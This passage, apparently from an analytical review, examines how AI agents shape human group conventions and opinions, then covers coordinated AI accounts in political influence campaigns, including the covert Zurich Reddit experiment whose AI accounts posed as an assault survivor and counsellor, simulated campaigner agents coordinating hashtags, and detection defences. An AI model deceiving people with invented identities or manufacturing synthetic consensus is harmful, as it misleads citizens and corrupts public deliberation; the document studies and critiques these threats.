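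### Who moved towards whom

Chen and colleagues also measured how far each participant's wording moved towards the other side's average starting point. With three agents, the agents seemed to move further than the people, though three agents are too few to be sure. In every group with more agents, the people moved further.

In the group with 18 agents, it is unsurprising that the people moved further than the agents, since a person met an agent in about 78 per cent of rounds and an agent met a person in only 26 per cent. The group with eight agents is better evidence, because the people still moved further even though they met agents in 35 per cent of rounds and agents met people in 70 per cent. This may be partly because the agents started close together, so a person who copied any one of them moved closer to them all, while an agent that copied one person might still have been far from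 the others.

To trace the final wording, the researchers took each word that survived to the last five rounds and checked who had used it in its first three rounds. Their score is 0.5 if agents and humans used the word equally often per head. With eight agents, the average was 0.607. Because the score adjusts for group size, this means that an agent used these words early on about one and a half times as often as a person did, which puts the eight agents' share of early uses at roughly 44 per cent. The paper describes the score as agents contributing 60.7 per cent of the final words, which doesn't account for the adjustment.

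A similar score for concepts, which are clusters of descriptions with similar content, was only about 0.36 with eight agents, so people still supplied most of the ideas about what the figure looked like. With 18 agents the score reached 1, meaning every surviving concept came from agents.

The agents' influence seems to come from their number and their shared starting point, rather than from any single agent being especially persuasive. When the researchers scored participants by how often others moved towards their wording, humans and agents did not differ significantly in any group. But the 18 copies of Qwen began with nearly the same description, while 18 people would probably have begun with many different ones.

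### From rabbits to triangles

The groups also ended up with different kinds of descriptions. In the group with three agents, people and agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit". In the group with 18, the common words were "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". A language model rated how much each description relied on real-world analogies, from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.80 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. The scores for describing the figure as a whole were 0.69 and 0.35, and the scores for describing an action were 0.39 and zero. Since agents made up three-quarters of the second group, these scores partly reflect how agents write.

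Like Qwen, GPT-5 uses few analogies. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used a game in which one partner describes one of ten tangrams and the other has to pick it out. Pairs of people used analogies in 68 per cent of their descriptions, pairs of a person and GPT-5 in 24 per cent, and pairs of GPT-5 copies in 5 per cent.

Pairs of people cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6 and raised their accuracy from 81 to 93 per cent. Pairs of GPT-5 agents kept writing geometric descriptions of nearly 60 words and reached 99 per cent. Pairs of one person and one GPT-5 agent reached only about 70 per cent. One reason may be that GPT-5 was no more likely to reuse its wording after a human partner had understood it than after a failure. When its partner was another copy of GPT-5, it did reuse wording that had worked.

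Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to use short analogies. Analogies rose to 53 per cent in mixed pairs and accuracy improved, but these pairs still did worse than two people. A few lines of instructions can restore the analogies, but they don't give a person and an agent the same understanding of a figure. The instructions also raised the rate at which people took GPT-5 for a human from 12 per cent to 59 per cent, which is no different from guessing.

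### Wording that people used but liked less

After the tangram game, people rated how far they agreed with their group's final description. Those in the group with 18 agents agreed less than those in the group with three. From the published test result, a randomly chosen person from the group with three agents would agree more than one from the group with 18 about 87 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. People in the group with 18 agents were also more inclined to think that AI had taken the lead, though this difference was not quite significant.

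Chen and colleagues attribute the result to two opposing forces. They showed participants nine rounds each had played and asked whether the partner had been human or AI, and how willing they were to adopt the partner's sentence. People were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, if they believed the partner was an AI. They were more willing if the sentence was close to the group's average, which the researchers interpret as conformity pressure. In the group with 18 agents, however, people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt sentences from partners they took for AI.

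The reversal is based on at most 54 ratings by six people from the same session. The ratings are also hypothetical and concern partners whom people believed to be AI, whether or not they were. Someone who identifies agents by their talk of triangles may dislike that talk more than the AI. The overall analysis treats 495 ratings from 55 people as independent, although each person supplied nine. It explains only a fifth of the variation. The increase in conformity pressure with the number of agents was not statistically significant ($p = 0.17$).

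The payments are a simpler explanation. In a group with 18 agents, someone who kept writing "rabbit" would score badly in most rounds. She could earn more by switching to triangles, without feeling any pressure or changing her mind about the figure.

This explanation doesn't make the result harmless, because people also benefit from using the common wording in ordinary life. Suppose a housing office adds AI agents that all file reports of mould under "moisture event". A clerk who thinks "mould" is clearer can keep writing it, but colleagues who search for "moisture event" won't find her reports. Each additional agent makes it harder for her to keep using "mould", even if no agent argues with her.

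The experiment doesn't show whether the effect depends on the majority being AI. Researchers could put six people in a group with 18 land surveyors, who might also start with geometric terms. If the six reacted the same way, being outnumbered by like-minded participants would be enough to produce the effect. AI would still make such a majority easier to assemble, since an employer can add 18 copies of a model in an afternoon but would struggle to find 18 people who describe everything alike.

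### More accommodating, more stubborn and weaker agents

Chen and colleagues ran three further groups, each with 16 people and eight agents. The ratio in the table is the agents' score for concepts divided by their score for words, so a value below 1 means the agents shaped the wording more than the ideas.

| Eight agents | Consensus | Ratio of concepts to words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 0.534 | 0.60 |
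| Told to copy their partners' phrasing | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own phrasing | About 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Weaker model, ordinary instructions | 0.725 | 0.46 |

The stubborn agents made agreement harder but influenced the ideas more than the words. The accommodating agents left more of the ideas to people. The weaker model could not keep its wording consistent from round to round, so people had no stable vocabulary from the agents to move towards and agreed more among themselves.

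Switching to the weaker model changed consensus by 0.19, more than the difference of 0.16 between the group with eight ordinary agents and the all-human group. A third of the participants is therefore not a general threshold at which agents disrupt a group. Chen and colleagues accept that the thresholds may depend on the model, but still recommend low shares of agents where people should set their own norms, and medium shares for brainstorming. The first recommendation is a sensible precaution. The second has little support, because the medium groups disagreed about how to describe a shape, and that doesn't show they had more or better ideas.

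### When one side of an argument disappears

In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) used a question that people argue about, whether red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. They placed 25 statements on a five-by-five grid, with slightly more answering yes than no. A participant at each position read the neighbouring statements and the previous one from that position, and picked the answer "this group would most likely agree with". After a minute, the participant rewrote it to suit the group, and the new version replaced the old statement at that position. The grid went through eight rounds, with new people in each.

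The researchers ran the grid with people only, with agents running Grok 4 Fast, and with half of each. Another language model coded each statement $z_i$ as 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for neutral. Polarization was the variance of these codes:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2.$$

Polarization started at 0.99, with fourteen yes and eleven no statements. It ended at 0.45 with people only, at 0.36 on average with agents only, and at 0.20 in the mixed grid.

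The agent-only figure is an average of 21 runs, but the human and mixed grids ran once each. The published uncertainty for the 21 runs implies that single runs typically differed from their average by about 0.3. Another agent-only run could therefore easily have produced either 0.45 or 0.20. Gaubert and colleagues call their findings preliminary and plan more runs.

In the mixed run, the "no" statements disappeared. A polarization of 0.20 could then mean either about 18 "yes" and 7 "neutral" statements or about 7 "yes" and 18 "neutral". Polarization would fall to zero if everyone said "yes", so losing a minority view counts as progress on this measure regardless of how the view was lost.

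The experiment didn't ask people for their own opinions, so we can't tell whether they read good evidence and changed their minds, which most of us would call a gain. Someone who doubted that red meat was harmful could pass on a yes statement because the group seemed to want one. When the researchers told agents in all-agent grids to give their own opinion instead of the group's, average polarization rose from 0.36 to 0.57, a change nearly as large as the gap between the human and mixed runs. The agents could also see the earlier statements while rewriting, whereas people had to remember them, so agents may have preserved some content that people lost.

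Suppose 11 of 25 residents object to a bypass, and a council passes their comments through such a process. After eight rounds, the text may contain no objections, even though all 11 residents still object. To show that the process had reduced division, the council would need to ask the same residents privately for their views before and after.

### Three agents against one person

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) tracked people's own opinions. They put each of 127 people from Britain and the United States in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. For 41 people, all three agents argued against the person's first answer. For 43, one agent opposed them and two supported them. The other 43 also started with one opponent and two supporters, but the supporters switched sides in the third and fourth rounds.

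Everyone discussed one question of fact, such as whether koalas are bears, and one of values, such as whether customers must always tip. They rated their opinion on a scale from −50 to 50 before the chat and after each of four rounds.

On factual statements, people facing three opponents moved furthest from their first answer. By the end, they had moved 0.75 standard deviations further than people facing one opponent and 1.04 further than people facing agents that switched sides. On values, the three arrangements made no reliable difference.

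These figures measure how far people moved, regardless of direction. Of the 41 people who faced three opponents on a factual statement, ten stayed on the agents' side of their starting point, seven moved further away from the agents, and 24 went back and forth. Nineteen of the 41 switched sides at least once, compared with 11 of 43 with one opponent and 16 of 43 with switching agents, but these differences could be due to chance. Unanimous agents seem to have made people waver more than they persuaded them. Since the agents always opposed the person's first answer, they were right whenever that answer was wrong, so some of the shifts were presumably corrections.

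*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, says that a unanimous majority inflates confidence. The full results don't clearly support this. With a unanimous majority, people's confidence changed by larger amounts midway through the chat, but it did not reliably rise more than in the other groups. Confidence rose most clearly when agents switched sides. People who saw this ended up more confident on factual statements than people who faced one steady opponent. Nothing had actually persuaded the agents in this experiment, so a designer could exploit the effect by scripting agents to appear persuaded.

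Three opponents also supply more arguments than one, so the number of voices may not explain the larger shifts. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence on this point because it compared several agents with one agent saying the same things. The several agents put more pressure on people and shifted their opinions further.

People trusted the unanimous agents least and the groups with one dissenter most. Lee and Lee conclude that people valued the dissenter, but the ratings average all three agents, and in the groups with a dissenter, two of the three took the person's side. The dissenter scored slightly lower than its companions, so people may simply have liked agents that agreed with them. Some people suspected that the unanimous agents were following a script, and they were right, because all three ran on the same model with instructions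 to disagree.

### An AI appointed to mediate

An AI can also join a group in an openly announced role. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which writes a statement that a group with different opinions can endorse. Google DeepMind researchers tested it with British participants (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). Its language model is now old, but the procedure is still a useful contrast to the mixed groups above.

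About five people first write down their opinions in private, knowing that an algorithm will write the group's statement. One language model drafts many candidate statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The software then chooses among the statements by treating the predicted rankings as votes.

Suppose five residents are discussing a bypass, and the candidate statements are "build it", "build it with noise barriers" and "don't build it". The model predicts that two residents would rank them in that order, two would rank them in reverse, and the fifth would put the noise barriers first. The noise-barrier statement would beat either alternative by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one resident likes it best. The real participants then rank the leading statements, criticise the winner in writing and vote again on revised versions.

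Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were participants who had been given some training and promised a bonus, not professionals. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer but no better at including the minority's view.

The evidence on criticism is more relevant to human agency. People preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. In a further test, they ranked revisions based on their criticisms above revisions the machine wrote without seeing those criticisms, so their objections affected the text. The positions members reported were also closer together afterwards than before, which did not happen in groups that only exchanged opinions.

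Someone still has to choose the voting rule for the election. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule could count everyone equally or give minorities more weight. An earlier version could be set to consider only the most dissatisfied person. The developers prefer rankings to scores, partly because people can exaggerate a score to gain influence. After the round of criticism, the original machine gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. Some groups would welcome that, but they should know about it before they start.

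A more basic objection is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy to work out their views together. Two neighbours may learn more from finding out why they disagree about a bypass than from endorsing a sentence about balancing everyone's needs. The round of criticism reduces this danger, because a resident can complain that her objection was left out, but the machine still searches for wording that people will approve.

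Later tests of AI facilitators, which join a live discussion instead of drafting a statement, have been less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three held five-minute discussions about how to divide real donations among charities. Facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, although people preferred having one. People often said the facilitator made the discussion more inclusive, but participation was no more equal than without it. The facilitator may have had little to add because the groups already had an incentive to agree, since closer agreement gave them more say over the donations.

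The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points, or $55 of a $1,000 budget. This result comes from an exploratory analysis of nine charities, where a few differences may arise by chance. If the effect is real, it is troubling because people reported more trust in the process under the same conditions.

*Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes a facilitator that follows a rulebook people can read and cites the rules behind each decision. The researchers told all 894 participants in advance that an AI would join, and instructed the facilitator to stay neutral on contested motions. Opinions moved towards the motions by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, though the discussion itself could have caused this shift. A readable rulebook helps outsiders check what the facilitator was meant to do, but a rule that looks neutral can still favour one side.

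A group of three can't detect a 5.5-point shift by watching its facilitator closely, because it never sees what it would have decided without one. Parisi and colleagues could look for such a shift because they also studied discussions without a facilitator. A council that uses AI facilitators could do the same by holding some randomly chosen meetings without them and publishing how the decisions differ.

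## Coordinated AI accounts in political influence campaigns

The people in those mixed groups had agreed to join an experiment, but readers targeted by a political influence campaign have not consented, and they take the fake accounts for fellow citizens. If enough coordinated AI accounts back the same view, they create a synthetic consensus, the appearance that many people agree.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI agents could make such agreement cheap to produce and hard to notice. The 22 researchers include Andrea Baronchelli, who also worked on the naming game. Their article in *Science* reports no new experiment, and its argument depends on other people's findings.

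### The case against swarms

Their first premise is that somebody could build a malicious swarm, which they define as a set of AI-controlled agents with five features.

| Feature | What it might look like |
|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | An account that claims to be a nurse in March still claims it in June |
| A shared goal pursued in varied tone and content | One account jokes about a candidate, another worries about her tax plans |
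| Adaptation in real time | The accounts drop an argument that readers ignore |
| Minimal human oversight | A person sets the goal but doesn't approve each post |
| Ability to work across platforms | The "nurse" also comments on a newspaper's website |

Older networks of fake accounts were fairly easy to find because they mostly repeated the same messages on a fixed schedule. The agents in the 2023 simulation Smallville already had identities and memories, so building coordinated AI accounts for influence campaigns only requires combining existing techniques in a way that works reliably among real people.

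The second premise is that apparent agreement changes people's opinions. Schroeder and colleagues write that citizens update their opinions according to peer norms more than evidence. The experiments in the previous section do not support so strong a claim, since unanimous agents made people waver more than they persuaded them. The article also cites laboratory findings that language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs. But *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026) discusses research in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by presenting evidence in conversation. This research shows that AI can argue well, but it provides little evidence about whether a crowd of accounts persuades by its size.

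The third premise is that a group judges well only if its members judge independently. Suppose 400 residents comment on a bypass, 240 in favour and 160 against. Somebody then adds 100 accounts that object, each in its own words. Readers now see 260 comments against and 240 in favour, so the majority seems to have switched, even though no resident has changed her mind and all 100 new objections come from one source.

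The damage can also spread to what real people think. Suppose $n$ residents estimate how many minutes the bypass would save, and the errors of any two residents have a correlation of $\rho$. If everyone is about equally accurate, the group's average is as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With no correlation, 100 people count as 100. With a correlation of 1 they count as one, and with a correlation of only 0.1 they count as about nine. A swarm therefore doesn't have to convince everybody. It can do harm by giving many residents the same slightly wrong starting point, and the average will then also lean the way the operator wanted. A local newspaper can have the same effect, but residents know that they all read it and can allow for that.

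### Conditional harms and a failed campaign

Schroeder and colleagues list further harms. Swarms could tell each community a different story, harass journalists and politicians until they withdraw from public life, or spread doubt about courts and election commissions. If people suspected that much of what they read was fake, they might retreat into private groups or listen only to celebrities.

The researchers call these pathways "conditional claims that may materialize" and say they are more likely where platforms reward coordinated messages and put engagement ahead of authenticity. They also expect some people to move to smaller communities and rely more on verified news outlets, which would reduce the harm.

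They give a counterexample from 2016, when the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a large network of human-operated accounts on Twitter. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure to its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to sow distrust, and that human operators couldn't work fast or cheaply enough to keep improving their approach. AI would help with speed and cost, but it would help much less if the content stayed concentrated among a small group because most people weren't interested in it. The 2016 figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and failing to detect an effect doesn't rule out a small one.

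### Ten campaigners among fifty agents

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a campaign to see how much coordination AI accounts would develop by themselves. Their platform had 50 agents, all running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaigners told to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 had personas based on real Twitter users from the 2020 American election, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

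At each of 50 steps, the feed showed an agent up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half picked at random from other accounts. Agents could post, comment, repost or follow.

The researchers compared three levels of coordination, running each one three times. At the lowest level, the campaigners shared a goal but didn't know who else was working towards it. At the middle level, they knew their teammates' names. At the highest level, they reviewed their results every five steps and proposed strategies, which another agent merged into a list of five.

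| Measure | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners' reposts that came from other campaigners | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts (ordinary agents: about 0.62) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaigners reposted (ordinary agents: 0.11) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary agents' reposts per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
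| Ordinary agents' comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents that know who their teammates are coordinate nearly as much as agents that plan together. They state that the agents had no explicit guidelines for coordinating. But according to their appendix, the prompt that named the teammates also included "explicit instructions for coordination", so some of the increase in coordination may come from agents following those instructions. The auditors of the 576 simulation studies would probably count the instructions as steering.

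More surprisingly, 82 per cent of campaigners' reposts came from one another even before they knew who their teammates were (first column). If they had reposted equally active accounts at random, the share would have been about 18 per cent, because each had nine teammates among 49 other agents. Agents with the same goal evidently recognised useful posts, and their shared goal produced most of the apparent teamwork.

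More than 80 per cent of sympathetic agents adopted the hashtag after at most ten exposures, while opponents took longer. Orlando and colleagues point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean endorsing the campaign. They didn't measure opinions, so the simulation is evidence about spread, not persuasion. Better coordination increased reposts but not comments or the diversity of the audience.

A fifth of this population worked for the campaign, a far larger share than any operator could manage on a national platform. The campaigners also wrote very similar posts, which would make real campaigners fairly easy to catch. By contrast, a swarm must vary its content under Schroeder and colleagues' definition.

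### The covert test on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI accounts on real users of the Reddit community r/changemyview without telling them. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The accounts posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments between November 2024 and March 2025.

Some comments answered the post directly, some imitated the community's usual style, and some were tailored to the poster. For the tailored comments, a second model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. Several accounts posed as people with invented personal histories, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

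In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as people's comments did. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because they randomly assigned posts to the different kinds of AI comment, but took the human figure from comments ordinary users had written, often with less effort. A delta also shows only that someone said their view had changed at the time, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

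The invented histories raise a further problem with the result, as well as an ethical one. When someone says he survived an assault, readers reasonably treat his experience as evidence. An account that invents such an experience gives them false evidence, so its success doesn't show how persuasive its arguments were.

The posters had invited strangers to try to change their views, but they hadn't agreed to be research subjects, and the community's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the study unworkable. In non-binding advice, the university's ethics committee had told the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules.

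The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. The posters learned of the experiment only after it was over, too late to refuse to take part. They could withdraw a delta, but it is harder to reverse a change of mind after half forgetting what caused it.

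The experiment gives some support to the fear that people can't tell AI accounts from human ones, since the accounts lasted for months in a community that is used to scrutinising arguments. It doesn't test synthetic consensus, because the accounts didn't pose as a crowd. The researchers also said they checked every comment before posting it.

### What campaigns produced before the midterms

Influence campaigns have used language models for years without running anything like a swarm. Michigan Public (2024) quoted Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, as saying that operators were mixing AI content with human work. He saw distribution as their main difficulty, because generating a post doesn't get it to people in a credible way.

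*Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the analysis company Graphika, found that AI had mainly increased the speed and scale of propaganda, although researchers had expected it to make propaganda more sophisticated. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) saw gains in both quantity and quality by October 2026, but still considered the effect on public opinion an open question. One of her examples is a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, who used Anthropic's Claude to mass-produce articles.

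OpenAI exposed more ambitious campaigns that month. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Russian group that used ChatGPT to help run a supposed Latin American think tank with an invented leader, Mia Clark. The think tank employed real people in the region, who wrote most of its original content and apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A separate Iranian campaign placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets under the names of at least seven invented journalists.

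Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reports that "ghost creators" in American politics reach millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats. The people on screen may be real, but their opinions aren't independent.

Platforms tend to report their response as the number of accounts they remove or suspend. X removed 42,000 chatbot accounts in July as part of a crackdown on spam (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). In October it suspended 13,000 accounts with alleged links to Iran, China and Russia (Sunil, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, 2026). These totals are weak evidence of influence, because they rise both when operators create more accounts and when the platform gets better at finding them.

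TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X identified about 200,000 accounts, but only 200 of them, or 0.1 per cent, posted against AI data centres, amplifying real American citizens. The total is therefore a misleading measure of the campaign against data centres. OpenAI had also found a cluster of accounts from China, which it named "Data Center Bandwagon", writing comments that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills.

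OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres, so residents who oppose one have reason to worry about how people will use such findings. If a fake account reposts a resident whose bill has doubled, that doesn't make her a Chinese agent. The repost makes her view look more popular than it was, and exposing the account may lead people to doubt that she sincerely holds it.

### What people saw

Attention is easier to measure than persuasion, though even the figures for attention are uneven.

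| Campaign | What it produced | What is known about its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian think tank in Latin America | Articles, videos and fake audio | Fact-checks and official denials |
| Iranian invented journalists | Almost 100 articles | About a dozen outlets, often with few reactions |
| Russian promotion of the "International Burke Institute" | Posts, logos and Telegram material | Few views for typical posts, 10,000 to 20,000 followers for some channels |
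| Russian stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy | 11 false stories | About 8% of posts about him on X in the week after each story |
| Russian celebrity videos before the midterms | At least 16 fake videos | Unclear, because bots inflated the view counts |

OpenAI rates the impact of campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian think tank a 5 and the Iranian journalists a 4. The Russian group got a 5 partly because officials had to respond to it. During protests in Bolivia, it released a fake recording of a water company employee saying that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, and the government denied the claim. The denial shows that the story reached officials and worried them, but residents may not have believed it, and some may have first heard it through the denial.

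The Burke Institute calls itself an expert community based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the ban on the accounts that promoted the institute. According to Bitdefender, a security company, OpenAI assessed that the accounts' immediate reach was limited.

The 8 per cent figure comes from the best measurement in the table. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University explain it to Jackson in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Their team studied stories from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516, such as one claiming that Zelenskyy's wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could compare the share of all posts about Zelenskyy that contained "Cartier" before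 and after the story appeared.

This count includes posts that mocked or corrected a story, so the 8 per cent figure measures attention rather than belief. Linvill argues that the operators wanted attention. They can influence a politician who mistakes the conversation on X for public opinion, even if no voters change their minds. Discussion of an imaginary shopping trip also diverts attention from the war. Influencers helped spread the stories, which fits Nimmo's view that distribution matters more than writing.

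The celebrity videos showed fake versions of well-known people, under a CNN logo, telling Americans not to vote for Democrats. The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) attributes them to Matryoshka, a network of accounts with links to Russia. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that bots then raised the view counts. False counts can attract real viewers, just as early recommendations attracted agents to songs. They can also impress whoever pays for the campaign, and they prevent outsiders from reliably knowing how many people watched.

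### Whether anyone changed their mind

After the vote on 3 November, CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) reported that the real harm may have been deeper divisions and less trust, rather than changed votes. Javaid (2026) agreed about the ads in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas.

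His victory is weak evidence that the fakes had no effect, because he might have won by more without them. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare how opinions changed among similar voters who did and didn't see the material. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, write that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remain. Nobody has shown that AI campaigns changed the result, but a change of a point or so in a few races could have gone unnoticed.

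Fake content may also affect people's opinions indirectly, when AI tools repeat it. Google's and Microsoft's tools repeated claims from a fake video about Talarico, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The next section covers this route.

### Has anyone documented a swarm?

None of these campaigns demonstrably meets all five parts of Schroeder and colleagues' definition. Mia Clark was a lasting identity, but the people behind her used ChatGPT for reports about wages, hiring and firing, so human oversight was far from minimal. The ghost creators' videos are too alike to count as varied. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts with links to China that used invented American personas and asked for code to automate logins on several platforms. But their operators also asked ChatGPT to polish their work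 reports, so staff who reported to managers were still involved.

The closest candidate for a network of AI accounts that adapts in real time with little supervision is a system from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. A Lawfare podcast description says leaked documents reveal a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy seems to be using AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. But GoLaxy's internal documents may describe what it hopes to sell, and they don't establish that its accounts operated this way.

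An effective swarm would be hard to document, so the lack of a confirmed case is only moderately reassuring. Much of the public record comes from AI companies that monitor their own services, and it omits operators who run open models on private computers. Still, the absence of evidence is not a sign that undetectable swarms are widespread.

The definition matters less to readers than to investigators. If ten employees use AI to run 100 accounts and approve every post, the campaign does not meet the requirement of minimal human oversight, but residents who read the comments are just as deceived. Greater autonomy mainly makes it cheaper to run such campaigns in many towns at once.

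### Defences and their costs

Schroeder and colleagues want to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, though they don't expect any defence to stop every swarm. They first propose that platforms continuously look for accounts that act together in statistically unusual ways, with public audits of the results. No one has to decide which opinions are true, because detection depends on who is behind the posts rather than on what the posts say.

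Coordinated campaigns are hard to identify because real people also act together. Members of a tenants' union may all post the same text on the morning of a council vote. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to covert campaigns. Its detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It flags 9,000 campaign accounts and 19,800 genuine ones, so if the platform automatically suspends every flagged account, it will silence more than twice as many genuine accounts as campaign accounts. The researchers want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for handling mistakes.

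Labelling posts is a milder measure than suspending accounts. Schroeder and colleagues propose optional "AI shields" that mark posts highly likely to come from a swarm and let each user hide them or move them down the feed. However, swarm operators could file false reports to get their opponents labelled. Labels for AI-made content are different because they don't show whether people are speaking for themselves. An immigrant who uses a chatbot to correct her English is still expressing her own views, whereas a paid troll who types every word isn't.

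Content labels are also hard to apply reliably. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in which most chatbots couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even content they had made themselves. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation passed for human journalism more than half the time.

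Provenance means reliable information about where a post or an account comes from. Its strictest form is proof of personhood, which requires each account to belong to a real human. The simplest proof is an identity document, but millions of people online have none, and a dissident who has to give a platform her name may stop posting. In a better design, a trusted organisation verifies once that someone is a person and issues a cryptographic credential, and the platform confirms that the credential is valid without learning whose it is. If each person gets only one credential, someone who wants 100 accounts needs credentials from 100 people.

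That would make the fake majority in the bypass example much more expensive to create. Criminals could still hijack verified accounts, and somebody would have to run the trusted organisation. Verification also would not have stopped several of the campaigns above, because the think tank's staff, the influencers who spread the Zelenskyy stories and the ghost creators' actors are all people and would pass.

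Disclosure laws target hidden uses of AI. Since 2019, California has prohibited passing bots off as human to influence how people vote. The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, require providers to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Those who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

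Calling this a regulatory "vacuum" is therefore too strong, but the rules work best on people who can be identified and fined. A political party or marketing company has a reputation to lose, whereas a covert group in another country will ignore the rules. Schroeder and colleagues add that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may not want strict rules. They also suggest reducing the financial incentive, for example by denying advertising revenue to content that swarms have spread.

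AI companies such as OpenAI can ban operators, but the operators can move elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links a campaign that Anthropic had disrupted to one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. The companies made this connection because they published their findings, which supports Schroeder and colleagues' proposal for a network of independent observatories that pool evidence.

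The most dangerous defence is to answer swarms with more AI accounts. Schroeder and colleagues would allow this only with clear labels, independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation, because a government could use the same tools to suppress dissent. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reports that the United States was interested in acquiring AI for overseas propaganda campaigns, and its headline quotes the aim to "suppress dissenting arguments". Too many counter-accounts, even honest ones, could also drown out the residents they were meant to protect. In the bypass debate, a notice that 100 of the objections came from one operator would help residents more than 100 automated replies.

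## Feedback between AI systems and what people believe

A chatbot can make a view look more popular than it is, as fake accounts do, but without invented voices, because it learns from real people and then advises them. Suppose a resident tells a chatbot that driving across town takes 20 minutes. If developers train the next version on such conversations, it may give that figure to her and her neighbours. She takes the answer for a second opinion, although it is partly based on her own estimate. She then repeats the figure with more confidence, and the developers train the following version on what she said.

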